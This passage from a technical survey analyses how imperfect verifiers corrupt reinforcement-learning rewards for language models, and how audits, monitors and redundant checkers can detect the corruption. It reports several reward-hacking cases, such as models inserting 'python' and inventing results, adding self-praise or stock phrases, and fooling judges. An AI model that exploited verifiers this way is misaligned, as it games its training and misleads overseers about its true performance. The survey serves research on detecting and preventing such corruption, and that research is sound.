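| True accuracy at the end | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 33% | 60% |
| 30% | 43% | 60% |

In the top row, the model has learned to solve more problems. In the third, it has learned only to write a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and in the last, it has become worse. The verifier need not have changed in any of these rows. It may have accepted that kind of wrong answer from the start, before the model began writing it.

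The homogeneity test can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers at a pass rate of 40 percent and then continues at 60 percent. If we treat the model as a single arm with δ at 0.05, the test raises an alarm about 2,800 answers after the change, in every row of the table. If we loosen the test enough that normal progress doesn't trigger it, corruption that raises the pass rate equally fast won't trigger it either.

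One might hope that honest progress has a recognisable shape. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, trained three models on school mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization. The reward rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. A formula with three adjustable numbers,

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t},$$

explained at least 91 percent of the variation in each training curve. A sudden acceleration is therefore not suspicious in itself. A good fit isn't reassuring either, because the theory behind the formula describes how training increases whatever reward it receives, deserved or not.

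Ghosh and colleagues instead compare the training reward with the reward on held-out problems. For two of the models, in the runs with four responses per prompt, the held-out reward lagged behind the training reward. They interpreted this as a sign that the models were exploiting the training reward, but ordinary overfitting could produce the same lag. And if the same verifier scores both sets, the comparison can't detect exploits that work equally well on new problems.

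The final level of the reward can be just as uninformative. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, strong and weak models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, and only hidden tests showed that the weaker models' programs were much worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, concludes that the only defence is to measure accuracy separately on held-out problems.

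Engineers can store a set of old responses and have the verifier score them again from time to time. Because the responses are fixed, the verifier has changed if their scores shift by more than chance would explain. This check would detect a faulty update in the middle of a run, but not a verifier that has always accepted a kind of wrong answer missing from the old responses.

A monitor that reads the responses has more information. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on scores from a judging model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the total score kept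 rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The divergence began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run.

An AI agent then received the prompts, responses, scoring criteria and total scores, but not the separate scores. The agent compared early responses with late ones, guessed what the model might be exploiting, and narrowed down when the exploitation began. The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases, whether or not it could see the total scores. The agent succeeded because it could recognise self-praise as irrelevant to quality, an ability it had not learned from the rewards. All six test runs contained corruption, so the experiment measures how accurately the agent can date corruption but not how often it would mistake real improvement for corruption.

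## Random reward errors and errors the learner can trigger

In most of the runs that planted a bonus for self-praise and similar features, the model learned to collect the bonus. Random errors at the same rate would have given it nothing to learn. The pattern of errors can therefore matter more than their rate when language models are trained against imperfect verifiers.

### Random errors and Youden's J

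Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and nothing else about an answer affects its chances. Statisticians call the difference between the two rates *Youden's J*:

$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6 .$$

A correct answer then earns 0.6 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier. *Rate or Fate?* derives the effect on training with group relative policy optimization. The method subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the average difference $J$ between correct and wrong answers unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. In large groups, the average advantage of correct answers is therefore $J/\sigma$ higher than that of wrong ones.

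Let $w$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly. In the simplest case there is one correct and one wrong answer, and training adjusts the log-odds $z = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$. Raising $z$ slightly raises the log-probability of the wrong answer at the rate $1-w$ and lowers that of the correct answer at the rate $w$. If we weight these rates by the advantages and by how often each answer occurs, the expected push on $z$ is $-w(1-w)J/\sigma$. A change in $z$ changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much, so

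$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2 ,$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction of learning. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, which means that the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. At $J = 0$ there is no systematic change. As long as $J$ is positive, its size affects only the speed. If the model is right half the time, σ is 0.49 for the verifier above and 0.5 for a perfect one, so learning runs at about 61 percent of its normal speed.

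*Rate or Fate?* trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
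| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The collapse occurs between $J = 0$ and $J = -0.1$, as the theory predicts. But training stopped after two passes through the data, so the experiment can't confirm that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one. The theory predicts that they never will if training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller positive $J$ puts that point closer to the reference model.

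The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 ended at different levels. *Rate or Fate?* links this to how fast wrong answers disappear late in training, but its formulas for that stage imply that the verifier that never rejects a correct answer should have done better, and it did worse. The start of training offers a better explanation. When 87 percent of answers are wrong, the verifier that accepts no wrong answers accepts very few answers overall, so σ is only 0.19 and $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6. For the other verifier, which accepts 70 percent of wrong answers, σ is 0.44 and $J/\sigma$ is about 0.7. These figures assume large groups, but the experiment used groups of eight.

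The corrupted fraction can also be a poor guide to $J$. In the run that accepted 70 percent of wrong answers, about 61 percent of the rewards were corrupt at the start, more than the breakdown point of one half, and the model still improved. An adversary who controlled that many rewards could have ranked wrong answers above correct ones, but the random errors only narrowed the difference between them. Conversely, if a model already answers 95 percent of its prompts correctly, a verifier that accepts everything corrupts only 5 percent of the rewards, but its $J$ is 0, so training can't improve the model.

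### Flipping whole groups and single responses

$J$ does not measure how the errors within a group are related. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied this relation while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP's short programming tasks. A response's reward was the share of three tests it passed. In the main experiment, they made a new random decision each time a prompt came up, and with probability $p$ they flipped every test result for all 16 responses.

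Such a flip turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$ and the group's mean $m$ into $1-m$. The difference $r - m$ changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same, so an advantage $A$ becomes $-A$. On average, the advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A .$$

The factor $1-2p$ is also Youden's $J$, because both error rates are $p$. In the earlier group of eight responses with two correct ones, the advantages were +1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for incorrect ones. When 20 percent of rewards are flipped at random, these average +1.04 and −0.35, which still favours the correct responses.

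Late in training, the average score was 0.890 with clean rewards. It was within 1 point of that at every tested noise level up to 20 percent, 2 points lower at 30 percent, and about 8 points lower at 40 percent. At 50 percent, where the factor is zero, the average fell to 0.355, and results varied widely between runs.

The intervals are wide. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent interval for the difference from clean training extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval reflects only the variation between training runs, since every evaluation used the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for a response without a code block, so the rewards still carried some information even at 50 percent noise.

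Finer-grained errors did more harm at the same rate. The table shows the final scores of Qwen3 8B with 10 percent noise.

| What each random decision flipped | Runs | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 4 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 6 | 0.883 |
| One test's result for the whole group | 2 | 0.881 |
| All results for one response | 2 | 0.863 |
| One test's result for one response | 2 | 0.852 |

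All four kinds of noise give each response the same expected reward. But noise that flips the whole group together either keeps the order of the responses or exactly reverses it, whereas separate flips scramble it. Separate flips also create a training signal where there should be none. If all 16 responses are correct, flipping the whole group gives every response a reward of 0, and the advantages stay at zero. Separate flips at a 10 percent probability change at least one of the 16 rewards in 81 percent of such groups. If exactly one reward changes, that correct response gets an advantage of −3.9, and training makes it less likely. Plesner and colleagues caution that an argument of this kind doesn't prove which noise leads to better models, and two runs per setting are few.

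### Errors that depend on the response

In all these experiments, a wrong answer's chance of passing did not depend on its content. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such random errors with systematic ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their models had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so they could add errors of their choice and still track the true accuracy. They set the difficulty so that a model trained with a perfect verifier would improve from about 20 percent accuracy to about 90 percent.

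Some of the added errors were false negatives. One verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. Other errors were false positives, where a verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, or any response that contained a certain word. The table gives accuracy on new sums after training.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
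| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10 percent off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm here because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then learned the sums. However, if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, the model can't avoid the error and learns nothing there.

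Systematic false positives, by contrast, could stall training. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all responses to a prompt then got the same reward, so the advantages were zero. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and improving them then earned little extra reward.

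With "python", the model learned to write code for the sum and then make up the output, since it couldn't run the code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The results were similar with two other training algorithms, different random seeds and a 32-billion-parameter model.

The formula for random errors doesn't predict this collapse. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and every response containing "python" has a true positive rate of 1, so its $J$ can't be negative and, by the formula, accuracy should never have fallen. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. In this experiment, a response with the keyword always passed, while a response without it passed only if it was correct.

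### Which triggers a model learns

To find out why some triggers cause a collapse and others a plateau, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y) .$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from a perfect verifier. In the group of eight with two correct responses, a trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about 0.58. If it appears only in wrong responses, the conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

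They then picked about 60 short phrases that the untrained OLMo model used in 5 to 15 percent of its responses, and trained one model for each phrase with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. These four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
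| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and accuracy plateaued. When the advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over, while with "let me verify", it learned the sums and dropped the phrase.

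The frequency of a trigger phrase matters because the model also learns from correct rewards, which can discourage the phrase. Each prompt had a group of four responses. If a phrase appears independently in 5.9 percent of responses, 78 percent of groups don't contain it, and all the rewards in those groups are correct. At 12.8 percent, only 58 percent of groups don't contain it. A rare and unhelpful phrase can therefore disappear before the model has been rewarded for it often enough to learn it.

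The verifier's error rate before training doesn't show how much damage its errors will do. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, especially to OLMo, probably because one-sided errors teach the model to overestimate or underestimate.

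The same verifier can also be harmless for one model and ruin training for another. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier worked perfectly for it. But the same model collapsed at most settings of the near-miss verifier, which only made the other models plateau.

Models are less likely to exploit a trigger that works only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward in 80 percent of cases, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50 percent, the models didn't exploit the trigger. A correct answer always earned 1, so a model that could learn the sums would earn more by solving them than by using the trigger, which earned 0.5 on average.

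### How accepted errors can multiply

Moya and colleagues give a general condition for when accepted errors spread. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and they replace the steps of training with a smooth, noise-free movement towards higher reward. Each response is either correct ($G$), an accepted error or hack ($H$), or rejected ($N$). The probability that the verifier accepts a response is $a$, and the *hacked share* $q$ is the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong.

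For each group, let $s$ be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of $a$, which is $a[(1-q)s_G + q s_H]$. Since the probabilities of the three groups always add up to 1, this can be rewritten as

$$a(1-a)\big[(s_G - s_N) + q(s_H - s_G)\big] .$$

The log-odds of a hack among accepted responses, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, rise when this movement points towards hacks and away from correct responses. Taking its product with $s_H - s_G$ gives

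$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big] .$$

By Proposition 3.2, the hacked share grows exactly when the sum in the large brackets is positive. The *hack bias* is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. If the three directions stay the same, the bias increases with that share, so more hacks can make hacks grow faster.

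The *leakage* can be positive or negative. It is positive if the features that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones are even more pronounced in hacks. For example, suppose correct programs are usually shorter than rejected ones, and programs that just return the expected test outputs are shorter still. Training then favours short programs, so it favours these hacks most.

For a model with only three possible responses, one from each group, and a separate adjustable score for each, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2q$. The condition then means that the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. Real models use the same parameters for many responses, which can move this threshold.

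In a simulated bandit whose responses did share parameters, Moya and colleagues found that the share of hacked responses could grow from a lower starting point. Reward rose whether hacks initially made up 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 of accepted responses. Correctness improved when the initial share was 0.1, improved and then declined when it was 0.3, and declined throughout when it was 0.5.

The share of correct responses equals $a(1-q)$, where $a$ is the acceptance rate and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are hacked, so it can rise and then fall. If $a$ goes from 0.40 to 0.50 while $q$ goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of correct responses falls from 0.28 to 0.25. The training record contains no information about $q$, so an engineer would see only the rise in acceptance.

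The same thing happened in a language model with half a billion parameters. Its task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong before them. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Audits prevented this decline in other runs.

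### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper seems to contradict that of Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had trained a model on mathematics problems with supposedly wrong reference answers, and its performance had suffered surprisingly little. Zhu and Kang re-examined this data set and found that at least 16.4 percent of the answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

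After removing these problems, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different proportions of wrong reference answers. The model lost 1.5 points of accuracy when 10 percent of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. In the latter case, it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

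Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers by pointing out that they study different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues flipped results at random, deciding again each time a prompt came up. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong answers came from the model family being trained and stayed the same throughout, so the model could produce them often and be rewarded every time. Zhu and Kang also object that random flips don't reflect practice, because most verifiers follow fixed rules and repeat their mistakes.

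One verifier in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues wasn't good enough for training. It was a small judging model that replaced the tests and predicted whether a program would pass them. The true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score reached 0.871. Both judges accepted over 90 percent of the programs that really passed. Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each judge, so the comparison doesn't show which of the judges' errors caused the difference.

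Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error determines what kind of outcome to expect, and its rate determines how severe it is. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In one study, a judging model approved certain stock openings, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:".

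A systematic false positive isn't always exploitable. The leaky MBPP tests that Zhang studied raised the training reward by about 8 points, but the model's accuracy on held-out tasks was nearly the same as when it was trained with better tests. The false reward also didn't grow over 800 steps. The wrong programs that passed apparently had no common feature that the model could learn to reproduce.

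Something similar may explain why Zhu and Kang's model didn't collapse completely. When a reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one, so $J$ is negative for that problem, and if all the reference answers are wrong, $J$ is negative everywhere. But the wrong answer to one problem is of little use on the next, so the model could carry over mainly the required format to new problems.

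### Results that don't fit

Several results in the survey disagree with the theory of random errors. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. With 40 percent flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 percent on a standard test, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate ($J = 0.4$). Plesner and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained the same Llama model on programming with whole-group flips, but its scores fell well below their peak even with clean rewards.

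In another study, random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi suggest that the training setup explains part of this loss. It used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but lacked the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards, for which $J$ is 0, still raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the limit on updates reinforced behavior the model already had. Another is that its earlier training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete over half of them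 word for word, while a Llama model could do this for under 4 percent.

Differences between model families also appear with wrong reference answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the reference answers with the most frequent wrong answer of the model being trained. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all answers were corrupted, whereas Llama models received high rewards but did worse on new problems. The replacements were answers that the verifier had rejected, so some may have been right, as in the data that Zhu and Kang re-examined.

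*Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model already handles the task. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated false rewards in mathematics but not on difficult logic puzzles, and Llama-3.1-8B tolerated them in neither. A model that already handles the task well may need the reward mainly to bring out what it can already do, so its results would overstate how much noise a model can tolerate while learning something new. This seriously limits the evidence, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

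### How training changes the corrupted fraction

If random errors affect wrong answers more often than correct ones, the corrupted fraction ε falls as the model improves, as in the earlier example of a verifier with constant error rates. An engineer who measures ε at the start can treat that value as an upper limit while the model keeps improving. Results that assume a fixed ε remain valid, though somewhat conservative.

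The "python" verifier may produce few false rewards at the start too. But by the end of training, over 99 percent of Qwen's answers were wrong, and if nearly all of them contained the keyword, nearly all the rewards were corrupt. An error floor calculated from the initial ε would have been far too low for the trained model. A learner that can overwrite its evaluator can raise ε more directly.

Errors the learner can exploit are closer to the corrupt reward Markov decision process of Everitt and colleagues. Like the robot's shower, a response containing "python" always gives the same false reward, and the learner decides how often to collect it. A corruption budget doesn't fit these errors either, because once the learner has learned a trigger, almost every further response adds to the corruption.

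## What outside information makes corruption detectable

By the end of training, almost all the rewards given to the model that had learned to write "python" instead of doing its sums were false. Anyone who redid one of those sums by hand would have noticed. A trusted check like this, which reveals the true reward of a chosen observation, is called an *audit*. Moya and colleagues explain that an audit eliminates every rule for correctness that contradicts its result. It can therefore distinguish between two worlds that would otherwise look identical. A second sensor or a panel of judges can also do this, but only under assumptions that may fail.

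### Random audits

Suppose an engineer audits $n$ rewards drawn at random from a long record in which a fraction ε is corrupt. All $n$ turn out honest with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one corrupt reward, the engineer needs

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

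If 1 percent of the rewards are corrupt, it takes 299 random audits to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one corrupt reward. If 0.1 percent are corrupt, it takes 2,995. The number of audits needed hardly depends on the length of the record.

Audits need far less data than a test of the pass rate. The earlier test needed about 108,000 rewards, and exact knowledge of the honest pass rate, to detect a fault that corrupted 0.5 percent of the rewards. Random audits would find that fault with 598 checks and no knowledge of the honest rate. As the corrupted fraction ε shrinks, the number of audits needed grows as 1/ε, while the number of rewards needed for the test grows as 1/ε².

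Knowing the direction of the errors further reduces the number of audits needed. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the engineer can audit only the accepted ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 20 percent of all answers, and 1 percent of all answers are wrong but accepted. Then 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, and 59 random audits of them give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

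If all 299 audits find no corruption, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the rewards are corrupt. In a record of a million rewards, this still allows almost 10,000 false ones. When rewards have no maximum, a single false reward in 100,000 can ruin an average, and 299 audits would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of catching it. The result also applies only to the period from which the sample came. If the model later learns to exploit an error, ε can quickly rise from nearly zero to nearly one, so the audits have to continue throughout training.

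Detection also depends on what the engineer samples. In the example with 1,000 risky states, two of them corrupt, the agent settled in a state with a false high reading. Checking states at random would take about 1,500 audits to find a corrupt one with 95 percent probability. But the agent spends all its time in that high-reading state, so auditing a single reward it receives exposes the problem. That audit does not reveal the other corrupt state, which has a true reward of 1 but a low reading, because the agent no longer goes there.

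If an audit of 1,000 rewards finds 10 that are false, the corrupted fraction of all rewards is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. The audit identifies those 10 but doesn't show which of the unaudited rewards are false.

All this assumes a perfect auditor. If the auditor wrongly flags 1 percent of honest rewards, 299 audits of an entirely honest record will produce at least one false alarm 95 percent of the time. A single flag is therefore not proof of corruption, and the engineer has to know the auditor's error rate and compare the observed flag rate with it. With 1 percent corruption, the auditor flags 1.99 percent of rewards instead of 1 percent. Telling these rates apart takes about 1,600 audits if the chances of a false alarm and a miss are each held to 5 percent. Wrong flags are a concern in practice, since Zhang could confirm errors in only about 48 percent of the programs that extra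 tests had flagged as wrong.

Missed corruption is less of a problem if the misses are random. An auditor who randomly overlooks a fifth of the false rewards needs 373 audits instead of 299. But if the auditor always overlooks the same kind of false reward, no number of audits will find it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained against a judge that reasons before scoring fooled both that judge and the separate judge used as the gold standard.

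### Verified rewards in a bandit

Audits can also protect a learner that never checks whether it is under attack. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees each of a bandit learner's choices and rewards, and can then change the reward to any value between 0 and 1. The attacker can simply report 0 whenever the learner pulls any arm other than a chosen bad one. If the learner's regret without an attack grows as log T, where T is the number of rounds, about log T false rewards are enough on average to make it pull the bad arm in a constant share of all rounds.

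As a defence, the learner may pay to see the true reward in any round it chooses. One method, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward in an opening phase of exploration. The phase ends once the learner can name the best arm with an error probability of at most $1/T$. From then on, it pulls that arm and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker can falsify every one of them without any effect. The expected number of verifications is of order

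$$\sum_{i\neq i^\star} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm $i^\star$. With a million rounds and two arms 0.1 apart, this is about 1,400, ignoring constants. The regret is of order log T, as it would be without an attacker. Rangi and colleagues also prove that a number of verifications that grows more slowly than log T isn't enough to keep regret logarithmic.

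Secure-ETC may, with bad luck, keep exploring until the end of the run. A second method, Secure-UCB, avoids this by mixing verified exploration with ordinary play, and the number of verifications it needs is of the same order.

The result changes if the learner may verify at most $N$ rewards and the attacker has no limit. For some reward distributions, every learner then has regret of at least order $T\sqrt{K/N}$, where $K$ is the number of arms. With two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, this is about 14,000. The two results are compatible because the learner doesn't know the gap between the arms' mean rewards in advance. If the gap is 0.01, identifying the better arm takes roughly 140,000 verifications, so a learner with 10,000 can't reliably do so. If each verification counts as one unit of lost reward, the total loss in the worst case is at least of order $T^{2/3}$, which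 is 10,000 for a million rounds.

The learner can do better if the attacker has a budget $C$ and must act before seeing the learner's choice. Secure-BARBAR builds on the algorithm of Gupta, Koren and Talwar, which works in epochs and never drops an arm. Secure-BARBAR verifies the first pulls of each arm, up to a total of $B$. In later epochs, if an arm's unverified average differs from its verified average by more than a certain margin, the algorithm moves the unverified average to the edge of that margin. With 5,000 verified pulls per arm and a 5 percent chance of failure, the margin is about 0.02 plus a sixteenth of the arm's estimated gap.

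Corruption then adds regret of order $\min\{C,\,T/\sqrt B\}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. In a run of a million rounds with 10,000 verifications, $T/\sqrt B$ is 10,000, so the verifications improve the guarantee only if the attacker's budget $C$ is larger than 10,000. A similar method works against an attacker who sees the learner's choices, but the learner must know $C$. Rangi and colleagues leave open how to use a limited number of verifications efficiently against such an attacker when $C$ is unknown.

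### A small trusted set and a large untrusted one

When most of the data are corrupt, list-decodable learning can still produce a short list of answers that includes a good one. The learner can then use a few trusted observations to identify the good answer. Charikar and colleagues call this combination *semi-verified learning*. In the earlier example with clusters around 5, 20, 40 and 60, if an audit finds a true reward of 6, the cluster around 5 is almost certainly the uncorrupted one.

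On the order of $\log m$ trusted observations are enough to rule out the wrong candidates in a list of $m$. Suppose each trusted observation has at least an even chance of contradicting any given wrong candidate. After $k$ observations, a wrong candidate remains with probability at most $2^{-k}$, so the chance that any remain is at most $m\,2^{-k}$. For a list of 1,000, fifteen observations bring this below 5 percent, and doubling the list requires only one more. The method depends on the honest part of the data having a recognisable shape. A stream of passes and failures has no such shape, so the audits have to provide nearly all the information about the true pass rate.

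Raters who each judge several items provide more structure. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies a model with $n$ items, each with a true answer of yes or no, in which each rater judges a random set of $r$ items. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude. Any set of $r$ items has $2^r$ possible patterns of answers. If reliable raters make no mistakes and α is above $1/2^r$, the true pattern appears in more than $1/2^r$ of the ratings. Since the shares of all patterns add up to 1, at least one other pattern must appear in less than $1/2^r$ of the ratings, and the learner can rule it out.

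Doing this for every set of $r$ items leaves only a few substantially different answers for the whole collection. For instance, suppose each rater judges two items, and the learner can rule out that any two items have different answers. Then the answers are all yes or all no, and one trusted answer settles which. In general, the number of trusted answers needed depends on $r$ and the accuracy required, but not on $n$.

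With ten items per rater, the method works if more than one rater in 1,024 is reliable. If reliable raters are wrong 10 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about one in 357. At the threshold, the other raters can make all rating patterns equally common, and the ratings then contain no information. However, the method needs on the order of $n^r$ raters, where $n$ is the number of items and $r$ is the number each rater judges. For 1,000 items, this is about a million raters when each judges two items, and $10^{30}$ when each judges ten.

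Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use trusted answers to remove bad raters. Suppose 80 percent of the raters are malicious and the other 20 percent are wrong at most 1 percent of the time. A wrong answer can then get at most 80.2 percent of the votes, even if all the malicious raters agree on it, because nearly all the honest raters disagree. A larger majority must therefore be right. When the majority is smaller, the learner obtains the trusted answer and drops every rater who got it wrong. This removes either the majority or a minority of at least 19.8 percent of the raters, and in both cases nearly all of those removed are malicious.

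Malicious raters either answer correctly or lose their influence. The number of trusted answers doesn't grow with the number of items. But the proof assumes that honest raters' error rate is below a sixteenth of their share of the crowd, which is 1.25 percent if 20 percent of raters are honest.

### Observing a state from elsewhere

The robot can observe the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it can't discover that the reading is false. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, where a learner in one state may observe the reward of another. For example, a supervisor might tell the robot in the kitchen what showering is worth, or the robot might learn this from stories or by watching an expert. In this model, whether the information is corrupted depends on where the robot is when it receives it, not on which state the information is about.

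In the earlier two-state example, the readings are 0 for state A and 1 for state B, and at most one state is corrupt. This leaves an ordinary learner with three possibilities for the true rewards. A learner with decoupled feedback can observe both rewards from both states. Suppose it sees 0 for A and 1 for B from each state. If the true rewards were anything else, both states would be giving false information, which is impossible because at most one is corrupt. The true rewards are therefore 0 for A and 1 for B.

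Theorem 19 generalises this to at most $q$ corrupt states. The learner can determine a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, the proof uses a majority vote. At most $q$ of the observations are false, so at least $q+1$ are true. The true observations all agree, so they form a majority even if the false ones also agree with each other. With exactly $2q$ observations, the vote could be tied.

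Once the learner knows the true rewards, it can also identify the corrupt states by their false reports. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, the Bayesian agent's average loss per step tends to zero, whereas with ordinary feedback it could stay close to the maximum.

However, the learner has to visit enough states to collect these views. The theorem guarantees only that the expected time is finite, and the bound in its proof grows exponentially with the number of steps between distant states. A more basic limit is that the sources may all be wrong in the same way. If the learner observes the same false rewards from every state, it sees what it would see if those rewards were true. Everitt and colleagues mention irrational supervisors and biased evaluations, and such errors may occur in every state the learner visits.

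### Estimating accuracy from agreement

For language models, different checkers can score the same response, giving several observations of its reward. The checkers' agreement alone can then be used to work out how accurate each one is, without any trusted labels. This requires that each checker be equally likely to err on correct and wrong responses, and that the checkers err independently of one another.

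Let $Y$ be +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, and let $X_i$ be the verdict of checker $i$, coded in the same way. If the checker is right with probability $p_i$, the average of $X_iY$ is $a_i = 2p_i - 1$. Since $Y^2 = 1$, the product of two verdicts is

$$X_iX_j = (X_iY)(X_jY),$$

and because the errors are independent, its average is $c_{ij} = a_ia_j$. Anyone can measure this average, here called the correlation, since it is the share of responses on which two checkers agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three checkers give three such equations, and multiplying two and dividing by the third yields

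$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}.$$

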